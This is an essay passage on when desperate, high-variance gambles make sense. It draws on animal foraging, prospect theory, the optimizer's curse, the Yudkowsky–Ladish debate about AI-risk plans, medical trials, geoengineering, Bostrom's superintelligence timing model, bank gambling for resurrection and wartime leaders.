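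Choosing the variable dish didn't get the hungry lizards more food. Both groups ate about the same number of mealworms, as expected when the two dishes have the same average. The choice could have helped only if some lizards were so close to starving that an unusually large meal would have saved them. This seems doubtful, because the hungry group took about three times as long to eat the same amount, yet its average change in body mass was similar to the other group's. Banerjee and Thaker did not measure the lizards' energy budgets directly, so the hungry lizards may have preferred risk without being in the situation where the rule predicts that risk helps.

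A revised version of the rule, which *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* credits to Lim and colleagues, may explain some of the failures. They argue that an animal's preference should disappear when its energy budget is very high or very low. A bird that needs 100 seeds will die whichever feeder it uses, because ten visits can't bring in more than 80. This loss of preference resembles the behaviour of the weightlifters near the bottom of the ranking, who had little chance of a medal whatever weight they chose.

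The revision also makes the rule harder to test. If hungry animals show no preference, the rule may be wrong, or the animals may have been too hungry for the choice to matter. An experimenter can tell the difference only by measuring how much food the animals need and how much they can expect to get.

### Choosing between losses

People sometimes gamble to avoid a loss even when there is no threshold to reach. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine choosing between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. 80% of respondents chose the certain gain. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this reversal the reflection effect.

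Both majorities chose the option that was worse on average. The gamble gained an average of 3,200 in the first problem, more than the certain 3,000, and lost an average of 3,200 in the second.

Some people could have had a good reason to gamble on the losses. Someone who would be evicted if they lost 3,000 or more should take the 20% chance of losing nothing. But another pair of problems in the same paper makes this kind of explanation hard to believe. Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine they had received 1,000, then offered them a certain 500 more or an even chance of 1,000 more, and 84% chose the certain 500. They told another group to imagine they had received 2,000, then offered them a certain loss of 500 or an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% chose the gamble.

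Both groups chose between a cautious option that left them 1,500 richer and a gamble that left them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. Someone who needed 1,800 should have gambled in both problems, and someone who needed 1,400 should have refused in both. Most people instead chose according to whether the question described a gain or a loss.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losing 4,000 then feels less than a third worse than losing 3,000, so people may risk the larger loss for a chance of losing nothing.

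Losing money doesn't always make people take more risks. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found that most people who had just lost $30 turned down an even chance of winning or losing $9, which couldn't have recovered their loss. But when the choice was between a certain $10 and a one-in-three chance of $30, most took the gamble. The two options were worth the same on average, but only the gamble could win back the full $30. Thaler and Johnson called this preference the break-even effect.

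The gamblers behaved as though breaking even were a threshold they had to reach, but finishing $1 short would leave them only $1 worse off. A bird that finishes one seed short of the food it needs overnight may be dead by morning, however it feels about its position. The gamblers' threshold may disappear if they stop thinking about the $30.

One way to check for this is to imagine giving the decision to a newcomer who has the same resources and prospects but no memory of the loss. A new hockey coach who took over with six minutes left and the team a goal down would have the same reason to replace the goalkeeper as the previous coach. But a newcomer offered $10 or a one-in-three chance of $30 would have no losses to win back, and might well take the $10.

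A person who is losing may therefore feel drawn to a risky plan whether or not it improves their chances, so the feeling is only weak evidence that the plan is right. Suppose that losing people feel this attraction 80% of the time when a risky plan is their best option and 70% of the time when it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the plan was their best option, and then noticed that they wanted to try it, should raise that estimate to only about 53%.

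## Why desperate plans look better than they are

Someone who notices that they are drawn to a gamble can set that feeling aside, list every option and estimate each one carefully, and may still overrate the desperate ones. Most of the case for reducing variance rests on such mistakes, rather than on a dislike of variance itself.

### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose a failing newspaper has three plans for saving itself, all of them worthless, though the owners don't know it. They score each plan separately, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1. But the owners will choose the plan with the highest score, and on average that score will be 0.85. If they had ten worthless plans, the highest score would average 1.54.

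Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures and proves that the effect can occur even when the plans aren't worthless. The owners choose the plan with the highest score, so its score is at least as high as that of the plan that is really best. Its true value is no higher than the best plan's. The owners therefore overrate the chosen plan by at least as much as they overrate the best plan, and their error on the best plan averages zero.

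The curse is weaker when the plans differ a lot in value, because the owners are then more likely to pick the best one. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, they pick it 73% of the time, and their average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave the disappointment as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after finding an error in their simulation.

Errors that all the plans share matter less when comparing them. If the owners have overestimated how many people in the city read newspapers, every score may be too high by the same amount, which would leave the ranking of the plans unchanged.

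The curse affects desperate plans more because people know less about them. Suppose the owners consider ten cautious plans, which they score with a typical error of 0.5, and ten desperate plans, which they score with a typical error of 2. If all twenty are worthless, a desperate plan will get the highest score about 98% of the time.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the owners would have expected before they analysed the plan. Suppose the true values of such plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the error in an estimate has a standard deviation of s, the owners should multiply the estimate by 1/(1 + s²).

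The newspaper's cautious plan is a redesign, which the owners score at 1.0. Its desperate plan is to abandon print and start a television channel, which they score at 2.5.

| Plan | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Multiply by | Corrected estimate | Standard deviation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Television channel | 2.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

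The channel looked two and a half times as good as the redesign, but after the correction it is worth less than the redesign. The owners would have to score the channel at 4.0 before it matched the redesign.

Technology companies have this problem when they test product changes and launch the ones that do best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) say in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that test results for the changes a company launches often overstate the benefit. They developed a correction at Meta that shrinks each result by an amount suited to that experiment, and report that it removes more of the bias than existing methods.

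The correction can also favour the riskier plan, because it pulls every estimate towards the average and so raises those below it. If the owners had scored the redesign at −0.5 and the channel at −1, the corrected scores would be −0.4 and −0.2, and the channel would rank higher. People who think all their plans are terrible may have the most reason to doubt that judgement about the plan they understand least.

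It also leaves the channel with a wider spread, which matters if the newspaper has a threshold to reach. Suppose the newspaper will survive only if the plan's true value is at least 2. The channel has a 4.7% chance of being that good, compared with 0.4% for the redesign. The redesign is the better choice only if the threshold is below 1.1. If the scores already account for the newspaper's chance of survival, however, the owners should ignore the remaining spread and choose the redesign. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, likewise concludes that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

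Ben-Haim raises a harder problem, which is where the owners should get the average and the variance. The average affects the channel's corrected score more than the owners' own analysis does, because it gets 80% of the weight. If newspapers that start television channels average −1, the channel's corrected score falls from 0.5 to −0.3.

Ben-Haim offers a method that doesn't need these figures. The owners decide on the lowest result they could accept, then choose the plan that would still deliver it if the plan's estimate were off by the largest multiple of its typical error. If they need at least 0, the redesign's estimate can be off by 2 times its typical error and the channel's by only 1.25 times. If they need 0.9, the redesign's can be off by 0.2 times and the channel's by 0.8 times. The channel becomes the better choice when they need more than 0.5, so even a method designed for robustness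 can lead them to choose the desperate plan.

Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity discounts plans for surviving advanced AI much more harshly. He gives perhaps a 50% chance in practice to a plan that seems certain to work in theory, and 0% to one that seems to have a 40% chance. He thinks untested ideas in this field are even more likely to fail than untested ideas in computer security.

Even if he is right about the field, the correction alone is not enough to choose between plans. It applies equally to a cautious plan that nobody has tested, and if both plans' chances round to zero, the rounding hides the difference needed to choose between them. The harsh correction favors the cautious plan only if there is better evidence for that plan.

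### Assuming whatever the plan needs

Another way to overrate a plan is to stop asking whether it will work. Imagine that a yacht has lost its mast and its radio, and the crew are running out of water. They could stay on board, ration what they have and hope that a ship finds them, which they think has a 1% chance. Or they could row the dinghy to an island marked on an old chart. (The yacht and all its numbers are invented.)

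Suppose a captain wants his crew to abandon their yacht and make for land. When somebody points out that the chart may be wrong, he replies that they are dead if it is, so they may as well assume it's right. He gives the same answer about the current, the weather and whether they can land through the surf. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the plan's best possible chance falls from 20% to 4%, then 0.8%, then 0.16%. Staying on the yacht would give them six times that final chance.

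Yudkowsky objects to basing plans on improbable assumptions. He says people who make one comforting assumption of this kind make more as further unpleasant facts come up, usually without counting them, and soon have a plan for a world nothing like the real one. If there were an argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, he says, a person could use it exactly once.

The captain's reasoning is sometimes sound. The crew can ignore situations in which all their plans fail, because those situations add nothing to any plan's chance of success. If staying on board were certain to kill them, they would lose nothing by assuming that the chart was right. The captain's mistake is to say that they are dead if the chart is wrong. A ship might find them whether or not the island exists.

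Multiplying can also make a plan look worse than it is. The four assumptions may not be independent. If the chart is right about the island, it may also be right about the current and the landing place. Suppose the first assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 60% chance if the ones before it are true. The dinghy then has at most a 4.3% chance. Or the crew may have two independent ways past each obstacle, each with a 20% chance of working, which gives them a 36% chance at each stage and 1.7% overall. Either figure is better than the 1% chance they have if they stay on board, provided nothing else goes wrong.

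Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's warning about comfortable improbabilities, but distinguishes them from things that must work for people to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it is legitimate to start working on one of them even if the others are unlikely to come together in time. In the same way, a sailor can mend a leak in the dinghy without believing in the island, and can keep rationing water while she does it. The crew go wrong when they act on all four assumptions at once and leave the yacht.

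### Chances nobody has thought of

Ladish took the idea of playing to one's outs from Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game. If a player is far behind and trying to limit her losses will almost certainly fail, she should work out which cards could still win her the game and play as though she will draw one, even if she doesn't believe she will.

In the comments on Ladish's post, one reader objected that card players know their outs and people in the real world don't. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs a person can list may be a small share of those that exist. Someone playing to the outs they can think of may destroy others without noticing. The reader added that people can make this mistake just by failing to ask whether there is another way, without consciously deciding that there isn't.

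Another commenter noted that one of the outs may be that things are less bad than they seem. Suppose a player has 40 cards left to draw, two of which would win her the game on the next turn, but only if she gives up her defences now. That gamble gives her a 5% chance of winning. She is nearly sure that her opponent holds a card that will beat her, but there is a 12% chance that he doesn't. If he doesn't, and she has kept her defences, she will win half the time. Keeping her defences therefore gives her a 6% chance, which is slightly better than the gamble. The commenter concluded that people should hardly ever play to their outs, and should try to learn more about their situation instead.

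This is a good argument against plans that destroy other options, but the size of the loss matters. Suppose the yacht's crew give the dinghy a 5% chance, and the rescues they can imagine on board add up to 3%. Unforeseen rescues could happen to the dinghy too, since a fishing boat could pick it up halfway. Staying is therefore better only if unforeseen rescues add over 2 percentage points more to the crew's chances on board than to their chances in the dinghy. If the 3% was the crew's estimate of being rescued in any way, it already includes unforeseen rescues, and the crew shouldn't add them again.

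The crew could roughly estimate the missing amount from past cases, if they knew of any. If half the crews who survived on drifting yachts did so in ways they hadn't expected, doubling the 3% would be reasonable, and would be enough to keep this crew on board. People worried about AI can't do this, because the event they fear has never happened.

Ladish replied that finding outs is very hard, but that anyone trying to increase humanity's "dignity" faces the same difficulty. He expects that in most futures where people survive, some of them will have worked out what could save them and acted on it. He said at the time that he knew of no outs himself, and he was working on things an out might require while hoping somebody would find one. This is much less drastic than the name suggests, and it probably wouldn't worry the first commenter much.

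### Being ready for a lucky break

Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because of a model error in its favour, meaning that the situation turns out to be easier than people thought. He thinks some surprise of this kind is much more likely than the particular miracle that somebody's scheme depends on. Desperate schemes waste resources that people would need to take advantage of such a surprise. He imagines the survivors as people who still have those resources, along with a realistic view of their position and the good sense to use the surprise when it comes.

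The yacht's crew might fire all their flares tonight, in case there is a ship just over the horizon. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a ship will come into view later in the week, and that it would rescue them half the time if they still had flares but only one time in ten if they didn't. Firing the flares tonight lowers their chance of being rescued later by 1.6 percentage points (4% × (50% − 10%)), so they should do it only if it has more than about a 1.6% chance of working.

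People can easily forget this loss, because nobody can name the lucky break in advance and nobody on the crew is in charge of it. But a good enough gamble is worth the loss. For example, the crew should fire the flares if a ship passes every night on a known route.

Yudkowsky could be right that most surviving worlds contain patient realists even if patience isn't the better policy. Suppose 900 crews stay on their yachts, where 2% survive, and 100 crews take to their dinghies, where 5% survive. Of the 23 surviving crews, 18 will have stayed on board, even though leaving was much safer. To favor patience, he must also claim that it is what saves the survivors, and his argument about resources supports that claim only where a gamble uses up something they would need.

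Ladish agrees with most of this and objects mainly to the mood. The phrase "dying with dignity" makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, whereas a card player who is far behind is alert and still trying to win. He answers the worry that his own phrase will encourage crazy or violent plans by saying that such plans are mostly stupid and unlikely to work, and that being behind doesn't improve them. A player with no outs should look for some rather than settle for the closest thing she can find.

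In his other reply, Ladish says he values Yudkowsky's skill at finding flaws in plans, but thinks that people who constantly hear that every plan will fail may stop trying to make good ones. He says a leading alignment researcher told him this had hurt their motivation. That is one person's report, and Ladish admits that he doesn't know how large the effect is.

A commenter on Ladish's post replied that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Even if the post moved most readers in a good direction, a few who went the other way could outweigh them. If one destructive plan cancels the work of 20 sensible people, the post has to inspire more than 20 sensible people for each reckless one to do net good. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but noted that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He gave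 the example of Aum Shinrikyo, though the Japanese cult did manage to release nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If only a quarter of such people carry out their plans, five sensible people for each reckless one would be enough to break even.

Other readers defended dignity as a practical aid. One suggested that when every plan seems to leave humanity with a 0% chance, people can't compare plans by their odds but may still be able to tell which is more dignified. This could work if their sense of dignity tracks real improvements. It could also lead them to prefer whatever looks respectable, as some coaches seem to do when they accept a narrow defeat.

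### Does Yudkowsky want less variance?

Yudkowsky tells people with terrible prospects to avoid wild schemes because such schemes almost never work, use up resources, usually do harm and require people to deceive themselves to believe in them. Someone who cared only about the average result could make all of these objections. So although his advice sounds like the variance-reducing claim, he isn't objecting to how widely the results are spread.

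He also depends on variance. He thinks everyone will die unless something unexpected happens, so his only hope is that his picture of the world is wrong. Keeping resources ready for a surprise increases the gain from good luck, so it has something in common with the bets that supporters of variance recommend.

He also does not rule out drastic action in principle. He says he won't do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and he believes that no such act would. If he came to believe that a particular plan would, he could not use this reasoning to reject it just because its results were uncertain.

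His position is therefore mainly an argument against self-deception, together with a prediction that honest people will find very few desperate plans worth trying. The prediction reduces variance in practice, but it is a factual claim. Someone who shares his pessimism about AI can reject that prediction for a particular scheme without self-deception if they have good evidence that the scheme works.

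Ladish and Yudkowsky differ mostly about which mistake is more common. Ladish thinks too few people are trying to come up with good plans, and Yudkowsky is more worried about people who have talked themselves into bad ones. Neither offers more than anecdotes about how often each mistake happens. Medicine has better records, because doctors have often had to decide whether to try something drastic on patients who would otherwise die.

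### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

In the late 1980s, most women whose breast cancer had spread to other organs responded to chemotherapy at first, but fewer than 5% were alive ten years after the spread was found. Doctors hoped to do better with higher doses, which had shrunk more tumours in laboratory and clinical studies of some drugs (Berry, Ueno and colleagues, 2011, *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*). The doses they wanted to use would also destroy a patient's bone marrow, so they planned to collect some of her stem cells or marrow first and return them afterwards.

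*High-dose therapy*, a report of a medical meeting, describes early results at Duke University in patients with a poor outlook. The treatment killed 18% of them, but 20% were alive and free of disease five years later. The report called these data highly promising, while stressing that doctors needed randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance.

Without a comparison group, nobody could tell how well these women would have done on ordinary doses. The Duke doctors gave high doses only to women whose cancer had at least partly responded to a first course of chemotherapy, so they weren't typical patients. In one later trial, 310 of 553 women responded to the first course. If 5% of all such patients would survive long-term without high doses, and all of those survivors were among the responders, about 9% of responders would survive long-term even if the extra treatment did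 nothing. Choosing younger or fitter patients could raise the figure further.

Many doctors and patients didn't wait for the trials. Berry and colleagues report that the use of these transplants for breast cancer in North America rose sixfold between 1989 and 1995. More than 20,000 American women had received them by the end of the decade, according to *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, an article by a patient advocate. Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* puts the total at about 30,000. The advocate recalls that people generally believed desperate circumstances called for desperate measures. Young women would say that if they died, they wanted their children to know they had done everything they could, and one transplant unit used this argument in its marketing.

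In *Presumed benefit*, Welch and Mogielnicki (2002) also list financial gain, politics and fraud among the reasons the treatment spread, and note that lawyers argued insurers should pay for it. So wishful thinking wasn't the only cause, and doctors whose own prospects weren't desperate had reasons to overrate the treatment.

The randomised trials were disappointing. In *Conventional-Dose Chemotherapy Compared with High-Dose Chemotherapy plus Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation* (2000), Stadtmauer and colleagues assigned 110 women to high doses and 89 to conventional treatment. After three years, 32% of the high-dose group and 38% of the conventional group were alive, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The cancer took a median of 9.6 months to progress in the high-dose group and 9.0 months in the conventional group.

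Berry and colleagues later combined the records of 866 women from six trials. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 11.0 months with high doses and 8.3 months with the control treatments. But median survival was 2.16 years against 2.02, a difference of about seven weeks that was not statistically significant. The risk of death in the high-dose group could plausibly have been anywhere from 25% lower to 2% higher, so high doses may have had a modest benefit, but not the large one that might have justified such a dangerous treatment. Berry and colleagues also couldn't find any group of patients who clearly gained from it.

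### Combination chemotherapy for childhood leukaemia

Doctors treating childhood leukaemia had even less to offer at first. Before 1950, according to *Acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, children with acute leukaemia lived for a few weeks or months. Doctors could give them blood transfusions and antibiotics, but no treatment for the disease itself.

Between November 1947 and April 1948, Sidney Farber and Louis Diamond gave the drug aminopterin to 16 children. *Dr. Sidney Farber (1903-1973)* reports that ten of them had temporary remissions, though most of the ten had been critically ill when treatment began. Many scientists were sceptical and thought Farber presumptuous. The remissions from later drugs were also temporary. Vincristine alone, for example, put about half of patients into complete remission, but the leukaemia came back (*Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*).

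Doctors then tried several toxic drugs together, and they had some evidence that this might help. Tuberculosis bacteria that resist one drug may be vulnerable to another, and drug combinations had improved tuberculosis treatment. *Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment* explains that cancer cells also vary, so a single drug can leave behind the cells that resist it. Experiments on animals with cancer also suggested that combining drugs might help.

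In a controlled trial that ended in 1964, Emil Frei and colleagues found that two drugs given together kept children with leukemia in remission longer than one, but all the children still relapsed and died. *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII* explains that researchers learned from this failure that the longer a child stayed in remission, the more likely the disease was to appear in the brain and spinal cord. Donald Pinkel, the first director of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, began a series of studies called Total Therapy, which combined several kinds of treatment. The studies gradually showed that doctors could cure a significant number of children with the disease.

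### What doctors could have known at the time

People remember these two treatments because of how they ended, so we can't use them to estimate how often drastic medicine works. They are more useful for checking which warning signs were visible beforehand.

Several obvious features don't distinguish the two cases. Both treatments were dangerous, had a plausible theory behind them, and produced early responses that didn't last. A pessimist in 1964 could have said that combination chemotherapy had been given a proper trial and every child had died. A rule against desperate measures would have spared thousands of women a useless ordeal, but it would also have stopped the leukaemia research.

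The early evidence for the leukaemia drugs was better than the evidence for the breast cancer treatment, despite the tiny number of patients. Nearly all untreated children died within months, so when ten out of 16 improved, the drug was the likely reason. Women with metastatic breast cancer lived for very different lengths of time, and about half of those in the trials lived for more than two years. A doctor who chose patients who would have lived longer anyway could get impressive results from a treatment that did nothing. In terms of the newspaper example, estimates of the breast cancer treatment's effect had a much larger error, so they needed a much larger correction.

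The women with breast cancer also had more to lose by forgoing ordinary treatment than children with leukaemia did in 1947. A child who took an experimental drug risked losing a few weeks or months of life, while a woman who died of high-dose chemotherapy might have lost two years or more.

Finally, Frei's trial compared two drugs with one and showed researchers what to work on next. Most women who had high-dose chemotherapy, however, had it outside a trial, where their results could show very little about whether it worked. Testing Treatments reports that researchers expected to take about three years to enrol 1,000 women in two trials, but needed seven because so many patients could get the treatment without joining. A thousand is only about a twentieth of the number of Americans who had the treatment by the end of the decade. A woman determined to have high-dose chemotherapy could have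 joined a trial and had a roughly even chance of receiving it. If more women had done so, doctors would have found out years earlier whether it worked.

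## Whether there is anything left to lose

In a count of long-term survivors, a death from high-dose chemotherapy and a death from cancer two years later are both failures. Many arguments for desperate gambles are based on the assumption that all failures are equally bad, so people can compare plans by their chances of success alone.

People who say they have nothing to lose are often wrong. A gamble can end in something worse than the outcome they would otherwise face, or bring that outcome sooner. It can also harm people who never agreed to it, or use up something that a later attempt would need.

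### Worse than the default outcome

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) asks whether his readers would play Russian roulette for a million dollars, and guesses that most wouldn't. He thinks someone who was broke and ill might reasonably answer differently. Suppose a sick woman has two years left and could use the money to buy a cure that would give her ten. With one bullet in six chambers, playing would raise her life expectancy from 2 years to about 8.3. A healthy woman with 40 years left would lower hers to about 33.

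A "great downside dilemma" is a similar choice for civilisation as a whole: whether to take an action that would greatly improve the human condition if it succeeded but could destroy civilisation if it failed. One of Baum's examples is geoengineering that puts particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet.

The particles stay up for only about five to ten years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise quickly towards where they would have been without the particles, while people were already suffering from the first disaster. Baum thinks this "double catastrophe" could even cause human extinction. Gradual warming, the default outcome, is bad, but a double catastrophe would be much worse.

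The risk also builds up over time, because warming could last for centuries. Baum cites an estimate of a 0.1% to 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which compounds to about 10% to 63% over a century.

Baum finds it plausible that civilisation could survive the worst of gradual warming but not an abrupt halt to the particle injections. If so, he says, it may be best to put up with the warming, however painful it is and however unlikely the halt. This holds only if gradual warming is certain not to destroy civilisation, and Baum describes scenarios in which much of the world's land would sometimes be too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. If gradual warming had a 2% chance of destroying civilisation, and the particles cut that to 0.5% but added a 1% risk of a double catastrophe, using them would be safer. In 2014, Baum thought that nobody knew enough to decide and that the decision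 could wait.

He also suggests making such gambles less tempting by improving the default outcome. Cutting emissions would make both gradual warming and an abrupt halt less harmful, even if the cuts were too small to solve the problem.

### Outcomes between success and failure

Some failures are much better than others. Imagine a flood has soaked the only copy of a medieval chronicle. A conservator can dry it slowly, which has a 5% chance of saving the whole text, or treat it with a solvent, which has a 15% chance. If the only possible outcomes are saving the whole text or losing all of it, the solvent is better.

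But suppose slow drying also has a 60% chance of saving a quarter of the pages, while the solvent ruins everything when it fails. Saving the whole text scores 100, and saving a quarter of it scores 25.

| Treatment | Whole text | A quarter of the pages | Nothing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drying | 5% | 60% | 35% | 20 |
| Solvent | 15% | 0% | 85% | 15 |

Slow drying is now better, although it is only a third as likely to save the whole text. The solvent would be better only if a quarter of the pages were worth less than about 17.

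Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's future has intermediate outcomes of this kind. Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. He said the concept was most useful if likely futures divided fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls this assumption Dichotomy and rejects it.

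One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. The paper replies that a permanent dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which any happy and peaceful future would nearly reach. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously.

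A third argument is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than any others that the others hardly matter. The paper does not settle this, but notes that different groups might divide up the resources. If only some of them used their share well, the value of the future could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible.

To show why this matters, the paper imagines that terrorists could soon use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a plan changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, and a catastrophe is worth 0, the plan gains

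(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

With K₀ at 100, the world government adds 1 point by lowering the risk but loses 5 by making the future less valuable. It is therefore 4 points worse than doing nothing, though someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would still choose it.

This example is less persuasive to pessimists. If a plan raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 2% to 3% but makes the future 5% less valuable, it still gains 1 point from the lower risk and now loses only 0.15, because humanity will probably never reach that future.

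Pessimists should worry more about futures worse than extinction. The paper describes one in which the solar system's resources support huge numbers of beings living long lives of excruciating suffering. As with the infected lake in the frog example, a small risk of something this bad can outweigh a larger gain in the chance of success. Even someone who thinks extinction is almost certain could therefore have reason to refuse a gamble.

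### The same failure, sooner

Baum also asks whether people should launch an AGI with a 50% chance of killing everyone if humanity otherwise has a 60% chance of dying out. If only the final outcome matters, and a successful AGI would remove the other threats, launching it is better because it lowers the risk of extinction from 60% to 50%. But the 60% risk might be spread over centuries, while the AGI could kill everyone this year.

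Bostrom has since considered what people now alive could gain and lose. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a heart patient considering risky surgery, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would either kill everyone at once or give them an average of 1,400 years. If the chance of disaster is x, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

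(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if x is below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If success would extend the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit falls to 33%. The simple model also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best choice is often to delay, though usually by less than ten years.

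People with an average of 40 years left have roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. If the risk of disaster is 50% today, waiting a year is worthwhile when it reduces that risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Someone who thinks a risk below the 97% limit is enough reason to launch could therefore launch too early even by Bostrom's own standard.

That standard counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations has far more to lose than 40 years per person, and could refuse the gamble while agreeing with all of Bostrom's forecasts. A commenter in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, complains that Bostrom doesn't put his central assumptions up front and states the surgery comparison as a fact. The abstract does say whose interests he is counting, but only after making the comparison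 without that condition.

Another difference between the heart patient and humanity is that the patient can refuse the operation. A company that launched a superintelligence would be gambling with the lives of people who had never agreed to it.

### Gambling for resurrection

People are more willing to gamble when somebody else will cover the losses. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but has only $95 million in assets. Its owners have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but don't have to cover the bank's debts. If the bank fails, a public insurer repays the depositors.

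The owners can make safe loans, which will leave the bank with $95 million. Or they can put everything into a property scheme with a 20% chance of leaving the bank with $130 million and an 80% chance of leaving it with $70 million. The table shows the average results in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Bank's assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Property scheme | 82 | 6 | 24 |

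The bank's owners receive whatever its assets are worth above $100 million. If the assets are worth less than that, the owners get nothing, whether the shortfall is $5 million or $30 million, so only the good results matter to them. On average, the scheme loses $13 million, but the owners gain $6 million because the insurer's expected bill rises by $19 million.

The owners would choose differently if the bank were healthy. If it had $120 million in assets, safe loans would leave them with $20 million. A scheme with the same possible dollar gains and losses would leave them with an average of only $11 million, because most of the money at risk would be their own.

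Economists call this kind of bet gambling for resurrection. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) note in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* that specialists have commonly believed for decades that troubled banks do this.

The usual historical case is the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s, which specialised in home loans. High interest rates had left many of them insolvent, and regulators let some stay open with insured deposits, so their owners had the same incentive as those in the example above. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring regulators to step in earlier. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) describes the law as a response to the belief that gambling for resurrection had been an important cause of the crisis. We can't infer how many associations gambled from what legislators believed, or from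 the number of failures, since an insolvent association might have failed whatever it did.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on American commercial banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the weakest tenth on two measures: its equity (assets minus debts) as a share of its assets, and the loss it could absorb relative to the usual variation in its earnings. Distressed banks were about 20 percentage points more likely to fail within three years than similar banks, while the average chance of failure was about 2%.

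On average, distressed banks became more cautious. Outside a crisis, their equity rose by about 0.8% of assets over the following year. They cut dividends, closed branches and raised new money from investors, and their share of bad loans fell. Banks that later failed also shrank and stopped paying dividends, though most raised no new equity and their losses left them deeper in debt.

Managers may have avoided gambling because they would lose their jobs if the bank failed, and regulators may have stopped others from doing it. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, some distressed banks may still have gambled, and the rest might have become even more cautious if their deposits had been uninsured. Other studies they review have mixed results. One found that American banks whose share prices had slumped tended to take more risk. Another found that about a third of Italian banks recovered from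 a sharp fall in profits, and that these were the ones that had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers.

### Leaders who are losing a war

Political leaders can have a similar incentive. Suppose voters will keep a leader in office only if a war ends at 50 or higher on a scale from 0 to 100. She could make peace now at 40, or order an offensive with a 25% chance of ending the war at 60 and a 75% chance of ending it at 10. The offensive lowers the country's expected result from 40 to 22.5, but it raises her chance of staying in office from 0% to 25%.

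In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) model this problem formally. Leaders in their model know more than the public about foreign conflicts, so voters can't easily tell whether a leader is taking sensible risks. Voters' attempts to control leaders can give some leaders a reason to gamble, including by prolonging a losing war.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even without private information. In their model, leaders need majority support from some group, whose members are more likely to give it if the war goes well. Leaders want more risk when they are heading for a bad result and less when they are heading for a good one. If the leader in the example could make peace at 55, she would refuse an offensive with an even chance of a 40 or a 90, although it would raise the country's average result from 55 to 65.

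Goemans and Fey apply their model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines attack merchant ships without restriction. Germany's leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. They had refused political reforms that might have satisfied the working class, and feared that a peace without territory or compensation would lead to revolution. Britain's leaders expected to win eventually and were willing to extend the vote, so they had less reason to gamble.

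The gamble failed. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and the German emperor lost his throne the following year.

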